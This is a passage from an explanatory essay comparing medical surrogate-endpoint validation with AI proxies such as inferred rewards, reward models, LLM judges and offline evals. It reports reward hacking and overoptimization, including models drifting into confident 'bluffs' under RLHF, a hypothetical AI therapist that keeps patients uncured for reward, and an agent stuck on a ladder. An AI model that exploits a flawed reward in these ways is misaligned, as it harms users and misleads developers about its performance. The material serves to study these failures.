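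The same problem can arise outside films when an environment's dynamics, the rules for what each action leads to, change. Adding the new film changes the dynamics because a click that used to lead to an old film can now lead to the new one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for every reward function there is another that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value for the actions whose consequences have changed. A value of 10 for the new film therefore fits the old data as well as −5 or 1,000.

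An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), shows that within its framework no inferred reward is guaranteed to remain correct when the dynamics change or when people weigh the future differently. This holds even if the researchers have the right model of how people choose. A change in the starting situation is harmless. A particular inferred reward may still carry over well to a new environment, but researchers can't tell from the old data whether it will.

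### Fit is individual-level evidence

Testing a reward on held-out choices measures how well it predicts behavior across choices or people while the system stays the same. Behavioral fit is therefore the counterpart of an individual-level association. Judging a treatment from a surrogate requires a trial-level association, and an individual-level one can't replace it, however many patients it comes from.

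Breast cancer provides an especially clear example. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if a pathologist then finds no cancer in the removed tissue, they have had a pathological complete response. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had later relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). Yet across trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on relapses (trial-level R² 0.03, interval 0 to 0.25). Critics objected that the analysis had few trials, which compared very different treatments, and some argued that the strong association among patients was enough. Buyse, Saad and colleagues reject that argument, whatever the faults of the analysis.

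Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to pay for, takes the same view. Weir and Taylor quote its guidance that "relying solely on patient-level association is not sufficient" for evaluating a surrogate.

Behavioral fit is also weaker than the breast cancer evidence because the cancer researchers compared the surrogate with actual relapses. A test of behavioral fit compares an inferred reward with more behavior and doesn't measure the true endpoint. Testing on ten thousand held-out choices would estimate the fit precisely, but it wouldn't show how a change of system would affect anyone.

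To get trial-level evidence in reading 1, researchers would build systems from different inferred rewards and randomly assign users to them. Each pair of systems would give one point on a graph of the change in fit against the change in benefit to users. In reading 2, each point would represent one change to a system, with the change in score plotted against the change in benefit. Both graphs require some measure of benefit other than the behavior used to infer the reward.

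### Perfect prediction is compatible with any reward

More varied menus would show whether the viewer follows pull or worth, but not necessarily what the viewer values. The viewer might choose the new film because they really want it, or because they can't resist a cliffhanger even though they would rather sleep, and both explanations predict the same choice.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this is. It assumes that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so fit is perfect. The observer wants to split this behavior into a reward function R and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner makes the two consistent. The same behavior could come from a person who is maximizing R, minimizing −R, or acting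 by habit and caring about nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is usually not the right one. If we know what a person does, we need very few extra words to describe a reward of 1 for doing exactly that and a planner that maximizes reward. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify the person's biases and how strong each one is. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic explanation gives one that is about as simple, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

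The theorem allows any planner, including ones that nobody would propose for a real person. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them plus enough data will be sufficient. But the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behavior, and good fit can't confirm them.

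### Rewarding a means as an end

People often choose something for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyze what happens when an inferred reward mistakes such a means for an end. Their example has three situations, which we can illustrate with an amateur musician's life. A concert is worth 20 to her, an ordinary day is worth 0, and a day of rehearsal is worth −1 because she dislikes rehearsing. When her AI assistant tries to arrange a rehearsal, it succeeds on 1 day in 100. On the day after a rehearsal, it can arrange either the concert or another rehearsal. Ordinary days follow each concert.

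The best plan is to hold a concert after every rehearsal. A full cycle then takes 102 days on average and is worth 19, or about 0.19 a day. The worst plan is to rehearse every day, which is worth −1 a day.

The assistant doesn't know these numbers and tries to learn them from her choices. When she chooses between a day of rehearsal and an ordinary day, she takes the future into account and almost always picks the rehearsal, since a concert will follow. But a common method of learning rewards assumes that people consider only the rewards within the stretch of time they are comparing. Marklund and colleagues prove that if she compares single steps like this one, and the comparisons connect all the situations, the method will not recover the reward of each situation. It will recover the situation's value, which also counts the rewards she expects afterwards. With these numbers, and an ordinary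 day set to 0, it learns the following:

| Situation | True reward | Reward inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Rehearsal | −1 | 18.6 |
| Concert | 20 | 19.8 |

The inferred reward reproduces her choice probabilities exactly, so no other reward could fit better. The true reward would fit very badly, because under the method's assumption it implies that she picks the rehearsal only 27% of the time. Yet an assistant that maximizes the inferred reward will schedule a rehearsal every day. This plan yields 18.6 a day in inferred reward, compared with about 0.4 for a plan that includes concerts, but the musician's true average reward falls from 0.19 to −1, the worst possible.

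A much smaller error has the same effect. If the inferred reward is 93% true reward and 7% value, daily rehearsals still score highest. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, can have this effect if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

Unlike a film's pull, which doesn't contribute to its worth, rehearsals do lead to concerts. But even a measure on the causal path to the true endpoint isn't safe here, because the assistant can keep producing the means without ever reaching the end. According to Marklund and colleagues, this can happen when highly rewarding situations can't recur often, while a situation that leads to them is unrewarding in itself but easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive handwashing whose inferred reward gives credit each time a patient resists the urge for a minute. The therapist might keep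 asking for one-minute efforts indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

The proof covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real inferred rewards are exact mixtures of this kind. The therapist is hypothetical, and the researchers expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix that particular fault. They do mention a system that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward and, on the way to a key, climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there.

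### When good fit is enough

Good fit is enough for some purposes even if nobody knows the true reward. If the film service chooses only among old films like those in the menus, the pull reward and the worth reward both select a film worth 3. More generally, a system that only does what a person would have done in the same situation leaves that person about as well off as before. It may save them effort, but it won't correct their mistakes.

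Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that such a system needs little information to meet the weakest of their standards. When a person is still learning what they like, the method that meets it gives full reward to whatever the person did last and none to anything else. The person's choices improve over time, so the copied choices do too, but the reward contains no information about anything the person hasn't tried.

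The observed range includes how often and in what order things happen, as well as the options themselves. The musician's assistant does nothing unfamiliar on any single day, but nobody had ever observed her rehearsing for a year without a concert. The range can also shift without any decision by the people who rely on the surrogate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues report that for advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival fell from 0.98 in an analysis of older trials to 0.46 in a more recent analysis of 22 trials and 16,762 patients. They suggest a possible reason is that patients now have more effective treatments after their cancer progresses. The older estimate also depended heavily on one small trial, so some of the drop may not reflect a real change.

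To use an inferred reward beyond the observed range, researchers need choices from varied menus. A menu offering one film with pull 3 and worth 1 and another with pull 1 and worth 3 would immediately separate the two film rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets an experimenter design the environments in which a person acts. If the experimenter can use only a few environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible selection.

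*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two people who pursue the same reward in different enough environments reveal it completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behavior. Researchers can then train a system for any other environment in which the same reward applies. One person who adapts to a changing environment would do as well. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the requirement as

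rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

P⁰ and P¹ describe the dynamics of the two environments, γ is the weight on the future, |S| is the number of situations, and E is a fixed matrix that matches actions to the situations where people take them. Each environment alone leaves |S| independent ways to alter the reward without changing behavior. The equation means that the two environments share only one of these ways, adding a constant to the reward.

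This guarantee assumes that both people act optimally. The 2024 paper gives an example in which the equation holds but they are only approximately optimal, and the learned reward performs very poorly in a new environment. Two nearly identical environments can pass the test, and small errors in behavior may then become large errors in the reward.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a single reward. They keep every reward that is compatible with the behavior of several imperfect people, given an upper limit ε on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. Adding another person never enlarges this set, and it is certain to shrink if

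ε < (share of the new person's time spent on new actions) / (number of actions already observed),

where an action counts separately in each situation. If the earlier data cover 50 such actions and the new person spends 20% of the time on others, ε must be below 0.004. On the scale that Kim and colleagues use, the average reward per action would be at most 0.02, so this person would have to be quite close to optimal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and with enough coverage the method can work even if nobody is near the optimum. But somebody has to know the limits on each person's shortfall in advance. The set also always includes a reward that is the same for every action, since any behavior at all is optimal under it.

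Varied menus are still not enough without a correct model of how people choose. Suppose that both worth and pull influence a viewer, in the following way:

log odds of choosing film 1 over film 2 = (worth₁ − worth₂) + k × (pull₁ − pull₂).

The number k measures how strongly pull sways the viewer. If the viewer picks a thriller over a comedy on 73% of evenings, the log odds are 1. If k = 0, the thriller is worth 1 more than the comedy. If k = 2 and the thriller has 1 more unit of pull, it is worth 1 less than the comedy. Both predict the 73% exactly. New menus will not reveal k, because choices depend only on each film's worth plus k times its pull. To find k, the researchers would have to know what at least some of the films are worth.

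Schwarzer and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong choice model almost always produces a wrong reward. However, the usual Boltzmann model still identifies the best behavior if people choose the best action more often than any other, whatever their other errors. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a 2023 worst-case result that arbitrarily small errors in the model of behavior can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward when actions vary continuously, as in steering.

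Their own method comes closer to medical validation than a test of fit does. They collect behavior on tasks with known rewards and train a model to predict the reward from the behavior, without assuming that people choose well. In effect, the researchers observe the true endpoint in their training data. The method still requires that new users behave like the people in that data, and that the situations with known rewards cover those the system will later encounter. Researchers can meet these conditions for an assigned task, such as moving an object with a robot arm, because they set the reward themselves. For films, they would first need another way to find out what watching one was worth to the viewer.

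## Do gains on a proxy predict gains in the outcome for AI systems?

Gains on a proxy sometimes predict gains in the outcome for AI systems, but the relationship can reverse when developers optimize the proxy harder, and it can differ between kinds of change. To test the relationship, researchers need many pairs of effects on the proxy and the outcome, just as medical researchers need many trials. Some have compared learned rewards by the quality of the systems trained on them, and a researcher at Spotify has treated each product change as a trial.

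### Optimizing a learned reward

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, then use the Boltzmann formula to find scores that make those choices likely. A reward model is therefore an inferred reward, and its accuracy on held-out choices measures behavioral fit.

Developers can use a reward model without changing the language model through best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. They can also train the language model to give high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability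 under the new model to its probability under the original.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a language model against a proxy before its answers get worse. They used a "gold" reward model instead of people to label the better answer in each pair, and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

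As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve

change in gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. In their RLHF experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

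A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 90% of a language model's answers are ordinary, 9.9% are good, and 0.1% are bluffs, which sound expert but are wrong. Their gold scores are 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The proxy scores match the gold scores, except that bluffs get a 2. When two answers are of different kinds, the proxy picks the better one 99% of the time, and someone who checked 500 answers would have a 61% chance of seeing no bluffs. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × proxy score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

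| β | Bluffs | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

A researcher who tested only values of β up to 3 would see the gold score rise with every gain on the proxy. Raising β further would then make the answers worse. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove more generally that the gap between training on a proxy and training on the true reward grows as the proxy's errors increase and as the penalty weakens.

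*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that an error on a rare enough answer has almost no effect on training. The guarantee covers a limited amount of training, and the answer must be exponentially rarer the longer training continues. This is consistent with the example, where the bluffs barely matter at β = 1 but dominate at β = 5.

Finding such errors in advance can take a lot of expert labor. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model used as a judge, which overrates various bad answers. Experts label some answers, and each label corrects the judge for that answer only. If 100 bad answers together make up 1% of the output, the paper's formulas imply that 7,000 labels on typical answers would very probably leave enough errors to spoil a heavily optimized model. About 1,500 labels would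 very probably be enough if the experts labeled answers the model might give after training on the flawed judge. In experiments with clinical notes and with flattery, labels on typical answers left the problem in place, while the targeted labels reduced it.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the quality of the trained system?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers of known quality. In the medical analogy, the choice of reward model corresponds to the treatment and accuracy to the surrogate, so each reward model gives one point on the graph.

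Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers to math, programming and other tasks. Benchmark accuracy correlated with performance on these tasks at 0.87 (R² about 0.76). By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.82 to 0.91, and its lower end would just miss IQWiG's cut-off for a highly reliable surrogate. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of the reward models share training data or were built from the same language model.

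Accuracy was much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models. Accuracy helped identify the worst reward models, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good systems. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the language model, most clearly when they had been built from a different base model than the one being trained.

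The difference between the two uses makes sense because picking the best of 16 answers is almost the same task as picking the best of four, whereas training changes the answers themselves. In the example with bluffs, only 1.6% of sets of 16 answers produced before training would contain a bluff.

Other studies also find that a reward model's accuracy predicts little about performance after training. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 between accuracy on three benchmarks and performance after RLHF, so accuracy explained at most 15% of the variation. This may be partly because all the reward models scored between 73% and 76% on the first benchmark, a range too narrow to show a relationship easily. A stricter score, which also checks the reasons a reward model gives for its choice, had a correlation of 0.95 on that benchmark, but its inventors ran the test, so the result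 needs independent confirmation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests benchmarks of individual users' preferences. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with performance after training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older ones.

Researchers have several explanations for the weak link. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the answers a language model gives during training can differ substantially from those in a benchmark. The reward model also has to distinguish between the answers given during training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group, so the language model had little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced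 the best system. This explanation is tentative because the researchers examined only eight groups of answers per judge.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, though some mistakes help training. Suppose a language model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall on the mediocre answer for a very long time, because frequent answers influence it more. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as bad can lead to the excellent one sooner. Shang and colleagues also designed versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

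### Each product change as a trial

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a preprint from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) applies the trial-level method to products built on language models. Suppose a company wants to change the instructions of its customer support agent. It can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares how many problems each resolves. A quicker option is an offline evaluation, or eval, in which a judge, often another language model, grades each version's replies to a set of sample requests. Schultzberg asks when a good eval result is enough to release, or "ship", a change without an A/B test.

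Companies usually validate an eval by checking that its judge agrees with people about individual replies. This is individual-level evidence, but deciding whether to adopt a change based on its eval score requires trial-level evidence that, across similar changes, gains on the eval predict gains in the outcome.

Schultzberg proves that this trial-level relationship and Prentice's main condition are independent, by constructing one case where only Prentice's condition holds and another where only the trial-level relationship does. In the first case, every change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 units. Users with higher surrogate values have better outcomes in half the changes and worse outcomes in the other half, with slopes chosen so that each change raises or lowers the outcome by exactly 1. Prentice's condition holds because, within each trial, once we know a user's surrogate value, knowing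 which version they had doesn't help predict their outcome. But the relationship between surrogate and outcome differs from trial to trial, so a new change has a 50% chance of doing harm whether it raises the surrogate by 1 or by 2.

In the other case, each change has exactly the same effect on the surrogate as on the outcome, so its effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But individual users' surrogate and outcome values also vary for unrelated reasons, so a user's surrogate value only roughly indicates which version they had, and knowing the version still helps to predict their outcome. Prentice's condition therefore fails in every trial, even though the surrogate is ideal for judging changes.

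Prentice's condition is usually impossible to check for an eval. The eval grades replies to sample requests and the A/B test measures customers, so nobody has both measurements for the same person.

### A rule for shipping, dropping or testing

The company can only estimate how its past changes affected the eval and the online outcome, and errors in those estimates distort the relationship between the two effects. In the cancer screening trials that Long and colleagues studied, the errors in the two effects were positively correlated, which made surrogates look better than they were. An eval and an A/B test normally use separate data, so their errors should be unrelated, and unrelated errors make the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's running example uses invented figures for 200 past changes to a support agent, with a true R² of 0.6. Real differences between the changes account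 for 80% of the variation in the estimated eval effects and 50% of the variation in the online effects estimated by A/B tests, and the rest is chance. The company would therefore observe an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The correction subtracts the known error variances before calculating R². Schultzberg tested it on simulated logs of 200 changes, with errors as large as the real variation and a true R² of 0.5. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones 0.53, though a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. The correction fails if the company grades the same customer sessions that it uses to measure the outcome, because the errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated at 0.98.

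For a new change in the running example, an observed eval gain of x percentage points gives

predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

where 0.5 and 0.05 are the average eval and online effects of past changes. The true online effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The company will ship a change if there is at most a 10% chance that it fails to improve the outcome. On a bell curve, this requires a predicted effect of 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points, which corresponds to an eval gain of 2.94. Below −3.02, the chance of a positive online effect is at most 10%, so the company drops the change. It runs an A/B test on everything in between. The upper limit is a surrogate threshold effect, with a 10% risk of error in place of the usual prediction limits.

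With this rule and a true R² of 0.6, the company ships 14% of changes and drops 6% without an A/B test, but still has to test the other 80%. It could skip the test for 43% of changes if R² were 0.9, but for only 3% if R² were 0.3.

These figures are for a company that knows the true relationship. Schultzberg also estimated the relationship from simulated logs of 200 changes each, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among shipped changes. The error rate averaged 3%, but 13% of the logs produced a rule with an error rate above 5%.

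### Pooled changes and biased judges

Pooling different kinds of changes can create a correlation between the eval and the outcome that doesn't exist within either kind. Suppose that edits to the instructions lower both the eval and the outcome by 3 units on average, and new language models raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on the eval and the outcome each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is 0. If the data contain equal numbers of each kind, the pooled covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, which gives an R² of 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. This R² comes entirely from the difference between edits and new models, and the company already knows which kind of change it made.

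In a more realistic simulation, the R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two pooled. The pooled rule was designed for a 5% error rate, but the rate was 10.6% among the changes of the second kind that it shipped. A rule fitted only to the second kind would have sent every change to an A/B test.

Schultzberg therefore recommends defining the classes of changes in advance and never pooling them. Buyse and colleagues advise analyzing several types of cancer treatment together if researchers first check that each type follows the same line by itself. The two recommendations are compatible, and Schultzberg suggests a test for making this check. The test can't detect differences that nobody recorded. In one simulation where a fifth of the changes followed a different, weaker relationship, the overall R² estimate was nearly correct, but 26% of the shipped changes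 were mistakes, against a promised limit of 10%.

A judge can also favor one version. Suppose a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, and the judge approves 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones from both versions. It will approve 58.55% of the old version's replies and 60.25% of the new version's. The measured gain is 1.7 points instead of the true 2.0, which is harmless if the same shrinkage happens with every change.

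But suppose the new version's writing style leads the judge to approve only 87% of its good replies instead of 90%. Its approval rate is then 58.3%, and the gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. One known cause of such bias is that language models tend to prefer their own writing. To detect the bias, people need to label replies from both versions, because a judge's accuracy on the old version is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new one.

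### Audit experiments

Once a company uses such a rule, it stops measuring outcomes for the changes it ships without a test. If the eval stops predicting the outcome only for those changes, the data from the remaining A/B tests may look much the same as before.

Schultzberg simulated this by altering the relationship between eval and online effects partway through. From then on, once a change's true eval effect exceeded 2 points, further eval gains lowered its online effect, as could happen if developers learned to please the judge. The simulated company considered 150 changes per period and shipped about 19 of them without an A/B test. The harmful share of these untested changes rose from about 6% to 31%. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

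The remedy is to run A/B tests, called audit experiments, on a random sample of the changes that the rule would have shipped. Because the sample is random, the results also apply to the shipped changes that the company did not audit. When the company audited 40% of the changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after the problem began, and went back to testing every change. The number of harmful changes shipped after the relationship broke down fell from 59 to 23 per run. Audits serve a similar purpose to the confirmatory trials that follow an accelerated approval.

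### A run on 183 headline tests

The preprint's one application to real data uses experiments by Upworthy, a media company that tested different headlines for the same article. Upworthy's public archive holds 32,487 experiments. Schultzberg started with a set of 4,873, then removed those from a period when the randomization had failed and those with too few viewers, which left 183. In each, the treatment was replacing one headline with another.

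For the eval, the language model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. It rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100. The online outcome was the share of viewers who clicked.

The estimates were fairly precise, since 93% of the variation in the eval effects and 74% of the variation in the click effects was real. Yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. The fitted rule required an eval gain of 134 points to ship a headline, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. Schultzberg also analyzed ten classes of headline changes separately. The highest R² in any class was 0.15, and the results in every class were compatible with no relationship, though none had more than 27 tests.

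The rule correctly excluded this eval as a predictor of clicks. But clicks are themselves a behavioral proxy. Like a film's pull, they show that a headline attracted people, but not whether they found the article worth reading. A clear headline may keep some readers from clicking on an article they would not have enjoyed. The low R² is therefore no evidence that clarity is a bad measure of what readers value, and a high R² would not have shown that clicks are a good one. The study demonstrates how to validate a surrogate, but it does not establish that behavior is a good measure of value.

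### The surrogate index

A company may care about an outcome that is too slow even for an A/B test, such as whether subscribers stay for another year. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019, combines several short-term measures to predict such an outcome. Researchers first use past records to estimate the expected long-term outcome for people with each combination of short-term results. They then run a new experiment that records only the short-term results, and calculate the same prediction, the index, for each participant:

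estimated long-term effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the comparison group.

Suppose a film service's records show that a subscriber's chance of renewing rises by 4 percentage points for each film they finish in a month and falls by 1 point for each film they abandon. A new menu leads subscribers to finish an average of 0.5 more films a month and abandon 1 more. The estimated effect on the chance of renewing is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = +1 percentage point.

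The main assumption is Prentice's main condition, applied to all the short-term measures together. Once we know those measures, also knowing which treatment a person received must not help us predict the long-term outcome. This is more plausible for several measures than for one, because a side effect that one measure misses may show up in another. The second assumption is that the relationship between the measures and the outcome in the past records still holds in the new experiment. If the new menu starts the next film automatically, some people will "finish" films they slept through, and the old figure of 4 points per film will be too high. In Schultzberg's first case, Prentice's condition held in every trial but the relationship kept changing, which shows why the second assumption is necessary.

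A surrogate that correctly shows whether a treatment helps can still be a poor guide to who should get it. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show this for treatments that only some people can receive. Suppose a treatment adds 3 units to both the surrogate and the outcome for half of a company's users, and adds 4 units to the surrogate but only 2 to the outcome for the other half. If the company can treat only half of its users and chooses those with the larger surrogate effect, each treated user's outcome improves by 2 units, compared with an average of 2.5 if it had chosen users at random.

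### Has any study used an independent measure of value?

None of the studies described here used an endpoint that measures what people value independently of their behavior and of a model's judgment. Gao and colleagues used another reward model as the endpoint, and Schultzberg used clicks. In the study of small judges, another language model graded the trained systems. Many of Malik and colleagues' tasks, such as math problems, have answers that can be checked without asking about preferences, but correctness is only part of what people want from an AI system.

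*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can keep an endpoint separate from the measure they are testing. AI agents made 1,255 attempts to write software tests that would detect known bugs. A successful test had to fail on the faulty code and pass once the bug was fixed, and neither the agents nor the judges saw the fix. The researchers asked whether a judge's rating of an agent's work helped predict success beyond what a developer would already know: whether the test ran, whether it failed on the faulty code, and what the attempt cost.

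The measure of prediction was the chance of ranking a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one. Ratings from the largest judge raised that chance by 5 percentage points, while ratings from four smaller judges made no clear difference. These results are individual-level because each data point is an attempt rather than a change to the system, but the ratings could not contaminate the endpoint.

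A proxy can look far better than it is when it is validated against a measure based on the same data. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a score meant to detect when two language models disagree about refusing a request. The score used the first 50 characters of each response. It ranked pairs correctly 98.5% of the time when checked against a keyword rule that used the same 50 characters, but only 59.2% of the time when checked against judgments of the complete responses, where guessing would give 50%.

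Weon and Kang caution that this result is sensitive to how the judges labeled disputed refusals. But they found the same problem in a controlled experiment with factual questions. When the score and its proxy both used only the first 50 characters, the score agreed with the proxy much better than with correctness. The gap mostly disappeared at 120 characters or more. A reward inferred from clicks could look equally convincing when a film service checks it against hours watched, because a cliffhanger increases both, whether or not viewers are glad they kept watching.

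## Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

The comparison with medicine is weakest in two places. First, hardly anyone disputes that death is a true endpoint, whereas every proposed measure of what people value faces serious objections. Second, a drug stays the same while doctors test it, but developers repeatedly adjust an AI system to raise its score on a proxy. Three other objections to the comparison are weaker, partly because medicine faces versions of the same problems.

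### Nobody can count captured values

The SHEP investigators could count strokes, but no test shows whether an AI system has captured someone's values. If there is no true endpoint, nobody can validate behavioral fit against one, and developers might as well use whichever reward fits the behavior best.

However, medicine's true endpoints include how patients feel, not only events that an outsider can count. Researchers learn about pain or quality of life by asking patients. They can't compare a pain score with the pain itself, so they check whether related questions get consistent answers and whether scores differ between groups that ought to differ.

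*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire developed in this way to measure whether users think an AI system shares their values. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that answers a teacher's email. It refuses a student's request for a thesis extension after a family emergency because the teacher has refused such requests before, but the teacher would have granted this one. The researchers collected 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies, narrowed them down with experts' help, and had 607 people rate AI scenarios using the remaining items. The final 13 items cover whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether its actions reflect it. Data from a second sample of 259 people confirmed this two-part structure.

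The questionnaire gives researchers an endpoint other than clicks, but it measures only what users perceive. A patient's report is nearly conclusive evidence of whether the patient is in pain, but a user can be wrong about whether a system serves them well. For example, the teacher might rate the assistant highly if she never sees the refusal.

Researchers could instead ask people for their considered judgment later, for example by asking viewers after a week whether they are glad they watched a film. Their answers would then reflect the night of lost sleep. But *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system. A year of cliffhangers may change what a viewer considers a good evening. Randomly assigning viewers to different services would show which group was gladder, but not whether one service had changed its viewers' standards.

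Later regret can reveal mistakes that a person didn't notice when choosing. But people may also regret a sensible choice because it turned out badly by chance, and they don't regret missing options they never knew about.

Choices under full information would exclude mistakes due to ignorance. But nobody can tell a viewer everything about a film without spoiling it, so researchers would have to use partial information or guess what the viewer would choose. Even a viewer who knows exactly how tired they will be may still press play. It is also debatable whether people should defer to an imaginary, fully informed version of themselves, who might have different tastes.

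Simplifying any of these measures loses information. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue that psychologists face a trade-off because a measure that is easier to read can be less faithful to what it is supposed to measure. For example, a five-point film rating is easy to compare across a million viewers but leaves out most of what an interview would reveal.

It is also unclear whose values to measure, since the email assistant affects the student as well as the teacher. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. If that is right, no single number could serve as the endpoint.

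The objection is therefore partly right, because validating a proxy against one of these measures shows only that the proxy predicts that measure, which is weaker than showing that a drug prevents deaths. But this gives developers no reason to trust behavioral fit instead, since it is no better justified as a measure of value. The candidate measures also tend to go wrong in different ways, so it is informative when they agree. If a new menu raises clicks, but viewers are less glad afterwards and fewer choose the menu once they know its effects, the company has good reason to drop it without first deciding which measure is the true endpoint.

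### If choice is what preference consists in

On a revealed-preference view, behavior is the endpoint itself. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to describe consumers entirely by what they choose. If a shopper buys apples when the same money would have bought pears, the purchase reveals a preference for apples. The theory requires consistent choices, so the shopper must not buy the pears on another day when the apples are just as affordable. A utility function then summarizes the choices and doesn't describe anything hidden behind them.

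*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) cites Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's famous analysis of addiction, which it summarizes as holding that an addict's drug use by definition reflects the addict's preferences. By the same reasoning, a viewer who picks the cliffhanger series prefers it, and the "worth" that the service supposedly missed does not exist. This view is attractive because anyone who calls another person's choice a mistake needs a standard for saying so, and may be imposing their own.

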